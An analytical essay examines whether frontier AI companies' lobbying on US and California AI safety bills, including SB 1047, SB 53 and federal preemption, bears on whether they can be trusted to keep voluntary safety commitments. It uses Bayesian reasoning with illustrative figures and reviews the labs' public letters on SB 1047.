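# AI Companies' Lobbying Against Binding Regulation as Evidence on Whether They Can Be Trusted With Catastrophic Risk

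## The labs' claim to be trusted and the rules proposed for them

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five have publicly acknowledged that their models may come to pose severe risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and all five have promised to manage those risks. In recent years, American lawmakers have tried to make such promises legally binding. Some labs opposed some of these proposals while others supported them, and since 2025 people and firms in the AI industry have spent large sums on elections. Does this conduct weaken the labs' claim to be trusted?

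The United States relies mostly on self-custody, in which the company that builds a dangerous AI system decides for itself whether it is safe to build and release. Congress has set up no licensing system for AI models. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) was still asking Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to evaluate the most capable models.

### What the labs have promised

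The best-known statement of the claim came with a request for regulation. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee at a hearing listed as "Rules for Artificial Intelligence" in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023). His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), gave reasons for confidence in the company. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving its GPT-4 model before releasing it. It had hired outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour, which the industry calls red-teaming. A nonprofit controlled the company, and legal caps limited what investors could earn. OpenAI has since changed that structure.

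Altman then proposed that companies test models internally and externally before release and publish the results, and that the government consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above some threshold of capability. He was blunter in his spoken testimony. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) quotes him proposing an agency with the power to "take that license away". Two years later he testified before the Senate again, with a different emphasis. Fortune (2025) reported that he now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

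Two months after the first hearing, on 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) jointly made a set of promises at the White House. The first was to test models before release, with independent experts doing part of the work, according to the White House fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy texts. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprints the full wording, under which testers should check, among other things, whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to build and whether it can copy itself. The promise covers only "major public releases" of models more powerful than any on the market in mid-2023, so it excludes models that a company keeps for its own staff. The companies meant all these promises to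 last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies went further, including xAI, which had not been among the seven. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, its own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commits every signatory to setting thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. In the extreme, signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risk below those thresholds. But the same text allows a company's approach to "evolve", so long as the company explains the change in public.

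Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* from GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

No lab claims in these documents that the public should rely permanently on its good judgement alone. Altman asked for a licensing agency, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough. The labs' claim is that they will restrain themselves until binding rules arrive, and afterwards on matters those rules do not cover.

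### One promise in two legal forms

A voluntary commitment is a safety promise that a company makes in public and can withdraw without legal penalty. A binding rule is a duty that the law imposes, with a penalty or liability for breaking it. For example, a company that has only promised to test its models for catastrophic capabilities before release can withdraw that promise and skip the tests without legal penalty, but if the law requires the tests, skipping them exposes the company to a penalty or liability.

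Under voluntary commitments, a company mostly checks itself. The Associated Press report in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the 2023 promises do not specify who will audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Outside testers need the company's permission, which can be slow to come. Four developers agreed at a British summit in 2023 to open their models to government testers before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had yet to do so by late April 2024.

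Anthropic's current framework is more elaborate than that. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether work on a model goes ahead. The board and a separate group of trustees learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the assessment if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models are just as risky. Outside review is required if the trustees ask for it, or if the assessment covers a model that Anthropic has determined can automate AI research and the public version omits important information.

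The company can also rewrite a voluntary promise. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its framework. Counting version 3.4, there have been nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026. In one small example from October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its own policy. It judged the lapse harmless and extended the interval to six months, without needing anyone outside the company to agree. Readers who hold that against Anthropic should also credit it for disclosing the lapse voluntarily.

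The larger change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the framework as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new version dropped the general pledge to pause, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. Anthropic still commits to delaying a model when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Its stated reason for the change is that if one careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post that separates its author's personal views from Anthropic's, notes that the company had always kept the right to make such a change, but adds that it had been easy to get the impression that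 the company was tying its own hands.

Three technology lawyers, Orzechowski, Wray and Shao (2023), concluded that probably nobody can directly enforce the White House promises, since they are neither statute nor regulation. A company that quietly breaks its promise still runs some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can treat a company's false statements about its own practices as deception. A company that openly withdraws its promise avoids most of that risk, though its reputation may suffer.

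SB 53, a California statute of September 2025, makes the promise binding. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a developer to publish a framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, serious crime without human supervision, or loss of control. The developer must follow its framework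 and publish a summary of the results by the day it releases the model.

The state receives reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risk from models that the company uses internally, which the 2023 promises left out. It does no testing itself. Employees who work on these risks can go to the Attorney General, and they can sue the company if it retaliates. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty for skipping the tests or misleading the public about them. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, about one five-hundredth of a year's revenue for the smallest company in scope.

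SB 53 is binding, but it lets each developer write its own framework, choose its tests and decide what counts as passing. A developer may loosen its tests if it publishes the new version of the framework and a justification within 30 days. The law penalises developers for skipping their tests or misleading the public about them. A company that backs SB 53 has therefore not accepted anything as strong as the licence Altman described in 2023, which an agency could have refused to grant.

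Still, the step from promise to statute matters, and a lab has explained why. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many other labs already did, and that without them labs could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes in order to compete. If that is right, a promise that a company makes in good faith may still not last. (Anthropic meets its SB 53 duties through separate documents, and its Responsible Scaling Policy still describes itself as voluntary.)

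### How a company influences a law

A company can try to change or stop a bill in several ways, which differ mainly in how easily an outsider can trace them to the company. The most open is a signed public letter to the legislator or governor that names the bill and usually gives reasons. The labs' letters on SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024, were of this kind.

Federal law requires lobbyists to register and to file quarterly reports showing who paid them, roughly how much, and which bills or subjects they worked on. They do not have to disclose which side the client took, so a report that lists a large payment and a bill could reflect support, opposition or a request to change one clause. State disclosure rules vary.

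Trade associations lobby for many firms at once. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's members include Amazon, Google and Meta. An association can oppose a bill on which a member has taken no public position, and outsiders seldom learn which members pushed for the opposition.

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The best known one focused on AI is Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, so their funding is easier to trace than their reputation suggests. Money is hardest to trace when it passes through nonprofits that tax law classes as "social welfare" organisations. These may campaign on legislation and, within limits, on elections, and they generally need not name their donors publicly. When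 one of them gives to a super PAC, the public filing names the nonprofit but usually not the donors behind it.

### Federal and state law

Much of this effort concerns which government gets to write the rules. Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from regulating air fares, so no state can impose stricter rules. SB 53 works similarly on a smaller scale, overriding new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It also gives way to any federal law that preempts it.

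Floor preemption overrides only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. The federal minimum wage works this way. Employers it covers must pay at least the federal rate even where state law allows less, but California can require more. A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years. For example, the House of Representatives passed a provision in May 2025 that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years.

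A moratorium need not come with any federal safety rule to replace the state laws it suspends. OpenAI's June 2026 position, by contrast, is that state frontier-safety laws should be preempted once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. The public could then be better or worse protected than under state law, depending on what the framework contains.

### From SB 1047 to the 2026 midterms

- 29 September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53.
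- 22 May 2025: The House of Representatives passes the ten-year moratorium as part of a budget bill.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.
- August 2025: Leading the Future launches with backing from AI investors and executives.
- 8 September 2025: Anthropic endorses SB 53.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.
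- December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act, the state's own frontier-safety law.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic's rewritten safety framework takes effect without the general pledge to pause.
- 3 June 2026: OpenAI publishes a policy agenda that backs SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315.
- 3 November 2026: Americans vote in the midterm elections for the whole House and about a third of the Senate.

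## What opposing a law can show about a company

None of the promises described above requires a company to support any particular bill, so a lab that lobbies against one has not broken a promise. Its lobbying is at most indirect evidence of how it will behave once safety becomes expensive. Critics of self-custody have drawn two arguments from that evidence, one about the sincerity of particular labs and one about the pressure on all of them. A reader can accept either without the other.

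### The character version and the incentive version

The character version runs as follows.

1. A lab asks the public to leave safety decisions to it, and offers its promises as the reason.
2. A lab that means to keep a promise loses little if a law requires the same thing.
3. Companies seldom spend money and political goodwill to escape a duty that would cost them little.
4. This lab fought a law that would have required what it had already promised.
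5. So the lab probably wanted to keep the option of breaking its promise.
6. So its promise is a poor reason to leave safety decisions to it.

Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), two former OpenAI employees, made a similar argument in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, written to California's leaders on 22 August 2024, the day after OpenAI came out against SB 1047. They wrote that developers had "already largely agreed to" the bill's requirements at the White House and in Seoul, and that the main difference was that the bill would force companies to show the public they were keeping those commitments. OpenAI's opposition therefore raised doubts about how strong the commitments were. The two men had resigned because they no longer trusted the company, and they had other grounds for distrust, such as their allegation that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures.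 They were "disappointed but not surprised" by the lobbying, which confirmed an opinion they had formed while working there.

Premise 2 is the weak one. A lab that promises to test its models has not promised to pay a fine when a state attorney general thinks the tests were poor. It may also think that a statute will fix the wrong tests in place. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives this as a reason for his mixed feelings about SB 1047. According to his *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic learned from its own framework that requirements of little importance can take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can rewrite its own framework far more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law, so a lab could sincerely promise something and still not want it in a statute. This is a good defence for opposing a bill that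 prescribes particular safeguards, but a much weaker one for opposing a law like SB 53, which lets each developer write and revise its own framework.

The incentive version does not depend on anyone's insincerity.

1. Safety work costs money and delays releases.
2. Frontier labs compete so hard that a lab which bears these costs alone may lose ground to one that does not.
3. So even a lab that meant its promises comes under pressure to weaken them, and to resist laws that would stop it from doing so.
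4. Outsiders cannot reliably tell when the pressure has won.
5. A law that binds every competitor eases the pressure, because nobody gains by skipping the work.
6. So a lab's good faith, even if it is real, cannot replace law.

Much of the support for premises 2 and 3 comes from the labs. Anthropic cited growing incentives to cut back on safety as a reason for backing SB 53. In July 2026 staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition about slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they acknowledged no lab could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Amodei has gone further, writing that he worries AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". Such statements are partly self-serving, since they excuse a lab for not slowing down, but they are also admissions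 that a lab's good intentions are not enough.

Anthropic's explanation for dropping its general pledge to pause fits the incentive version only in part. Anthropic reported that it had introduced stricter safeguards on its own in May 2025 without unreasonably burdening its operations, but doubted that it could do the same at higher levels of capability. It cited a RAND report's judgment that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A statute binding every lab would not make such security feasible. Anthropic also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate and ambiguous test results, which had made it hard to persuade others that models had reached a dangerous level of capability.

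There is also some evidence that a lab has accepted a competitive disadvantage on its own. At the end of November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The statement appears in a column hostile to him, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The only evidence for the delay is the company's word, and delaying a model by six weeks is much less than refusing to build it. Still, the delay counts against any reading of premise 3 on which competitive pressure always overrides safety.

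*The Closing Window* (2026) complicates the division between the two versions by arguing that AI companies select leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain enormously from continuing to build it. Such leaders may sincerely keep every promise as they understand it and still underestimate the danger, which would make them poor judges of whether their own models were safe.

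The two versions are also in tension. If competition drives even sincere labs to fight regulation, then fighting regulation is weak evidence of insincerity, so a critic cannot fully rely on both arguments for the same act. A lab that endorsed every safety bill would have a good reply to the character version, but the incentive version would still apply because the lab faces the same rivals as everyone else.

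### Other reasons to oppose a bill

In the character version, premise 5 follows from premise 4 only if no innocent explanation fits the conduct equally well. Three innocent explanations are common: the bill was badly drafted, complying with fifty state rulebooks costs more than complying with one, or the law would have exempted rivals. Critics prefer a fourth explanation, that the firm wants no oversight at all. All four predict opposition to the bill, but their other predictions differ.

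Critics outside the AI labs also objected to how SB 1047 was drafted. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), industry groups objected that the bill tied its thresholds to the average market price of cloud computing, although large customers negotiate their own prices, and that a state agency could redefine which models the law covered. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) asked whether a law should select models by the cost and quantity of computing or by the actual risk of the system. A company with this kind of objection would name the clauses it disliked, propose replacements, and soften its position once the legislature accepted some of them. Anthropic did roughly that, and Saunders and Kokotajlo, who disliked some of the changes it requested, credited it with raising specific concerns and then concluding that the amended bill was probably beneficial on balance.

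OpenAI (2024) proposed no amendments in its letter against the bill. It may have proposed some privately, since the letter mentions several months of contact with the senator's staff. But its main objection was that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and no amendment to a state bill could have resolved that.

OpenAI (2025) repeated this patchwork objection a year later, warning California's governor that some of the 1,000 bills then moving through state legislatures could slow innovation without improving safety. The worry is reasonable in principle, because complying with many slightly different reporting rules costs money without making anyone safer. A company motivated by this worry would accept the same duty from Congress and lobby for it about as hard as it had lobbied against the state version. It would also object less to a state that copied its neighbour's law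 than to one that wrote its own.

State AI bills have overlapped a good deal so far. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026 and identified four measures that recur across them. It also observed that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. For catastrophic risk, then, the number of bills introduced is a poor guide to how many conflicting rules a lab must follow. The explanation that companies oppose state laws to avoid a patchwork of rules weakens somewhat with each state that adopts the same four measures, though it would strengthen if the states began to diverge.

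Companies that complain about exempt rivals may mean domestic challengers, if a law covers only the largest developers. They may also mean foreign competitors, such as a Chinese lab that sells nothing in the United States and so isn't bound by American rules. A company that mainly objects to these exemptions should ask for wider coverage before it asks for the bill's defeat, and it should be more willing to accept a rule that covers its competitors. Location was a smaller problem under SB 1047 than some opponents implied. OpenAI argued that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, but Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that it applied to anyone doing business in the state, wherever they were based.

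Critics favour the remaining explanation, that the company wants no oversight. Such a company will tend to oppose whichever government is about to act. It will praise federal regulation in general but find fault with each federal bill that carries a penalty, and change its objections as lawmakers address them. It will object most to enforcement provisions. Saunders and Kokotajlo read OpenAI's conduct in 2024 this way. They argued that Congress had no intention of acting, that a later federal law could override California's anyway, and that OpenAI knew the existing federal proposals were no substitute.

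OpenAI's endorsement of three state safety laws in June 2026 is hard to reconcile with a blanket aversion to oversight. It fits better with a milder preference for oversight that lets companies write their own standards. A company can also hold several of these motives at once. An executive may sincerely dislike a clause and also be relieved to have something to object to, so the practical question is how much weight to give each motive.

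### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a way to do that weighing. In its odds form it reads:

P(T | E) / P(N | E) = [P(T) / P(N)] × [P(E | T) / P(E | N)]

T is the hypothesis that a company is trustworthy, meaning it will keep its safety promises when they become expensive. N is the hypothesis that it is not, and E is the conduct under examination, such as a letter against a bill. P(T) and P(N) are the probabilities a reader gives to each hypothesis before learning of the conduct, and P(T)/P(N) is the prior odds. P(E | T) is the probability that a trustworthy company would act this way, P(E | N) is the probability that an untrustworthy one would, and P(E | T)/P(E | N) is the likelihood ratio. The left side of the equation is the posterior odds, the odds that the company is trustworthy, given the conduct. Odds of x correspond to a probability of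 x/(1 + x).

The figures in the following example are illustrative. Nobody has measured them.

Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy, then learns that it opposed one contested bill. A trustworthy company might well do this for any of the innocent reasons above, so we might put the probability at 0.6, compared with 0.9 for an untrustworthy one. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.9, or two-thirds, so the odds that the company is trustworthy fall from even to 2 to 3, and the reader's trust falls from 50% to 40%.

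Suppose instead that the company opposed duties it had already promised to meet. Most of the innocent reasons are less plausible in this case, so the probability for a trustworthy company drops to 0.2. The probability for an untrustworthy company is 0.7 rather than 0.9, because even a cynical company may find it embarrassing to fight its own promise. The ratio is 2/7, and trust falls to about 22%. Untrustworthy companies are less likely to do this than to engage in the first kind of opposition, but it lowers trust more because trustworthy companies are even less likely to do it.

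The same figures imply that not opposing the contested bill is evidence that a company is trustworthy. If 60% of trustworthy companies and 90% of untrustworthy ones would oppose it, then 40% and 10% would not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4 in favor of trustworthiness, and a reader who began at even odds should now think the company is 80% likely to be trustworthy. Opposition can count against a company only if the absence of opposition counts in its favor.

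Prior opinion also matters a great deal. A reader who begins with P(T) at 90% ends at about 86% after the contested bill and 72% after the promised duties. One who begins at 20% ends at about 14% and 7%. The two can agree on every likelihood and still disagree about the company. The incentive version affects the prior, because if competition eventually wears down most promises, P(T) is low for every lab before anyone looks at its lobbying. The character version depends on the likelihood ratio.

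Ratios should be multiplied only if each act gives separate information. Suppose a company writes to a bill's sponsor and to the governor to oppose the bill, and its trade association issues a statement against it. Counting a ratio of two-thirds for each act gives 8/27, which would wrongly lower trust to about 23%, almost as low as if the company had fought a promised duty. Together, the three acts show only that the company opposed one bill.

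The ratio for the second letter should compare how probable that letter was, given the first, if the company is trustworthy and if it is not. A company that has decided to oppose a bill will usually write to the governor as well, whether or not it is trustworthy. If the probability is 0.95 in both cases, the ratio is 1 and trust stays at 40%.

Letters about different bills can also share a motive. OpenAI's letters of 2024 and 2025 both rested on the objection to a patchwork of state laws, so the second adds little evidence to the first. The same applies to good conduct. Amodei lists Anthropic's support for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as one policy of favouring transparency laws, so the three count as roughly one piece of evidence. New evidence comes from situations in which the possible explanations predict different actions. If a company that had objected to the patchwork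 then opposed an equally strict federal bill, that would be stronger evidence of its motives than a dozen more letters to governors.

### When support is also self-interested

Many people on the right and the left think a company's support for regulation deserves as much suspicion as its opposition.

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms shape regulation to serve themselves. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes George Stigler, the economist who formalised the theory, who held that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry". In the case of AI, the usual mechanism is fixed cost. A safety team, an audit and a legal department cost much the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a rule that a large company can easily afford may put a new one out of business. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) applies this argument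 to the calls for regulation that the chief executives of Google and OpenAI made in 2023. It also describes how Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to put duties on businesses that build products with general-purpose models, and to spare the companies that make the models. Capture can therefore involve resisting rules as well as supporting them, and a firm can welcome regulation in speeches while trying to shift its cost to others.

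The charge became a public quarrel in October 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). He also held the company mainly responsible for a state "regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

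Anthropic answered the accusation more fully a week later. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) pointed to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies, which Anthropic had backed and had proposed in an early form. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He said the company had objected to the proposed ten-year moratorium because the proposal offered no federal alternative.

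The exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 burdens small firms. The point about customers is less persuasive. A startup that buys access to Anthropic's models is a different kind of business from one that trains a competing model, and a firm could value its customers while hoping its competitors fail. Anthropic has also since proposed stricter rules that would exempt fewer newcomers. Quartz (2026) reported that its June 2026 framework would cover developers of sufficiently large models if they earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A well-funded challenger with few sales could cross the spending threshold. An Anthropic lobbyist said it was hard to imagine a startup reaching $500 million in revenue, but WIRED observed that a handful of promising ones arguably could, given what it now costs to build a competitive model.

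The accusation has persisted. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 Sacks called the agency Anthropic favours "a DMV for AI", after the state motor-vehicle offices known for their queues, and warned that models would wait in line for approval while China carried on. His complaint is about the agency's effects, and the proposal could be good or bad whatever Amodei's motives. From the left, Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026) rejected the president's view that AI needs no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that Amodei's plan to slow the pace of AI would entrench the incumbents, and that the outside evaluators he favours have personal or financial ties to Anthropic.

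All this shows that support for regulation can be self-interested, like most things companies do. Such support is evidence of trustworthiness only if an untrustworthy company would have been less likely to give it. If a trustworthy lab would endorse a mild bill with probability 0.8 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.7, the endorsement raises the probability that the lab is trustworthy from 50% to only about 53%. (These figures are illustrative too.) The second probability depends on how often firms seek rules in order to keep out competitors, and there is some disagreement about that. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is critical of a centralised AI regulator, claims that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for such barriers in recent decades. If so, support from a large lab is more surprising than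 Sacks allows, and therefore stronger evidence that the lab is trustworthy.

Costly signals can separate the two kinds of company. The research centre CSET defines these as statements or actions for which the sender is penalised if it fails to make good on them. A public commitment can be one. Anthropic's pledge to pause was such a commitment, and the penalty for dropping it turned out to be some criticism. Other signals impose their costs at the start, as licensing requirements do, or over years, as continuing verification does. CSET's weakest category for this purpose is signals whose costs a company can recover later. An investment in making models easier to interpret, for example, may pay for itself in better products. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) proposes a related check on how hard it would be to send the signal without doing what it stands for.

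Endorsing a law that formalises a company's existing practice is weak evidence of trustworthiness, because it requires little change. Anthropic described SB 53 as such a law, and other labs that follow the same practices could endorse it just as easily. The endorsement is still some evidence, since the company accepts a penalty for quietly abandoning the practice. Supporting a government power to block one's own releases is stronger evidence. Amodei asked for such a power in June 2026, but it would restrict Anthropic only if Congress agreed, so the less likely that is, the less the request shows. Accepting the same restraint immediately, at a loss and where outsiders can check it, is the strongest evidence of the three. If, for example, a trustworthy lab would do this with probability 0.4 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.1, a reader who started at even odds should become 80% confident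 that the lab is trustworthy.

Costly signals are expensive for honest senders too, so a lab that declines to send one has not thereby shown bad faith.

It also matters which rules a company supports when it has a choice. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) objects that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the far weaker SB 53. This omits Anthropic's more favourable view of the amended SB 1047, but the comparison is sensible. If a company supports only the weaker of two bills, its support is better evidence of how strict a rule it will accept than of its enthusiasm for regulation.

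### Three tests for the evidence

In the worked example, trust falls to either 40% or 22% depending on whether the company had already promised the duty it opposed. A bill usually mixes promised and unpromised duties, so each one has to be checked separately. The Seoul signatories had agreed to publish safety frameworks, and SB 1047 required developers to publish a safety and security protocol. But the bill also gave state officials new enforcement powers and created a Board of Frontier Models, which no lab had promised to accept. Saunders and Kokotajlo were right that the central duties overlapped. A lab that objected only to the board would have passed this test, while one that asked the governor to veto the whole bill would find it harder to pass.

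When a company opposes a law by arguing that a different government should act, its argument is more credible if it also supports a specific rule with a penalty attached. In its 2024 letter, OpenAI named three federal bills it supported and pointed to the voluntary commitments. It described one bill as backing the government's AI Safety Institute, one as widening access to research resources, and one as funding education and training. Going by that description, none of these measures would have required a developer to test a model or penalized it for not testing, so OpenAI's alternative as of August 2024 was not binding. An alternative also has to be roughly as strong as the rule it replaces, or a company could meet this standard by proposing a trivial one.

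*Did private conduct match public statements?* This is the hardest of the three tests to apply, and it applies even to the firms most committed to regulation. In June 2026 Anthropic publicly urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal one (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*). That autumn the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a small number of congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, argued that the draft would override state laws without the very strong federal standard that Anthropic had always said it would require in exchange. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that the text was a starting point for discussion, that it left states important powers, and that Anthropic would revise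 the part on preemption to match its public framework. Closing such a gap after a leak is less damaging than defending it, but without the leak nobody outside Congress and the company would have seen this one.

That is a general difficulty with the third test. Lobbying reports omit the client's position, so most of what the public knows about private lobbying comes from leaked drafts and former employees, which reveal more about some companies than others. A company whose papers have never leaked may look consistent only because nobody has been able to check.

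## The labs' letters on California's SB 1047

The fight over SB 1047 left a fuller public record than most lobbying does. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024 and amended it heavily that August. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic wrote to California officials about it. Both houses passed the final version at the end of August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. The letters and the bill's text are public, so readers can compare the labs' objections with what the bill would have required.

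### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, at a cost above $100 million. It also covered developers that fine-tuned (further trained) such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. A state agency could have revised the computing thresholds from 2027, which was one of NetChoice's complaints, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, so a startup that spent less would have stayed outside the bill.

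The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model commits with little human supervision. The definition included other harms of comparable gravity but excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

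SB 1047 required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to shut down every copy under the developer's control. The developer also had to write and follow a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model and when it would shut it down, and publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

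Developers would also have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent such harm, which in ordinary tort law means the care a reasonable person would take in their position. A court could have considered how good the protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. The lab would still have decided when to release a model, without needing an official's approval first, but the Attorney General could have asked a court to overrule it.

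Other provisions would have given outsiders more information about what happened inside the labs. From 2026, the bill would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. It would also have required a senior executive to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Employees could have gone to state officials if they had reasonable cause to think that the developer was breaking the rules, or that any AI model, even one too small for the bill to cover, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

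For a first violation, the maximum civil penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later ones it was 30%. For the cheapest covered model, these maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. The state could collect these penalties only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations by a developer, the Attorney General's main remedy was a court order.

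### What the labs wrote

Google and Meta sent their letters in June, before the August amendments, so the letters do not show what either company thought of the final bill. Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, argued that the bill would undercut innovation without substantially addressing known risks, according to Politico's *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to what he called unrealistic obligations on open-source providers, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta releases some of its models for anyone to download, so the bill affected it differently from OpenAI.

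The Markup (2024) noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote lengthy letters but said little in them about the bill's whistleblower protections. Google declined to comment on those provisions. The protections would have been awkward to attack in public, and the companies may also have had no objection to them.

OpenAI's letter came on 21 August, six days after the amendments. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Wiener that OpenAI supported the goal of developing frontier models safely but opposed the bill. Besides raising the worry about a patchwork of state laws, he argued that weapons risks are a national security matter, and that if states competed with the federal government for scarce experts, the response to those risks would be weaker. He thought states should concentrate on problems such as biased hiring software and deepfakes.

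Wiener answered the same day. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, he said that the letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill". That is nearly right. Kwon mentioned the protocols, the Attorney General's enforcement role and the Board of Frontier Models, the new state body that would have approved the agency's rules. But he objected to the state running them, and never argued that a particular duty was too strict or badly drafted.

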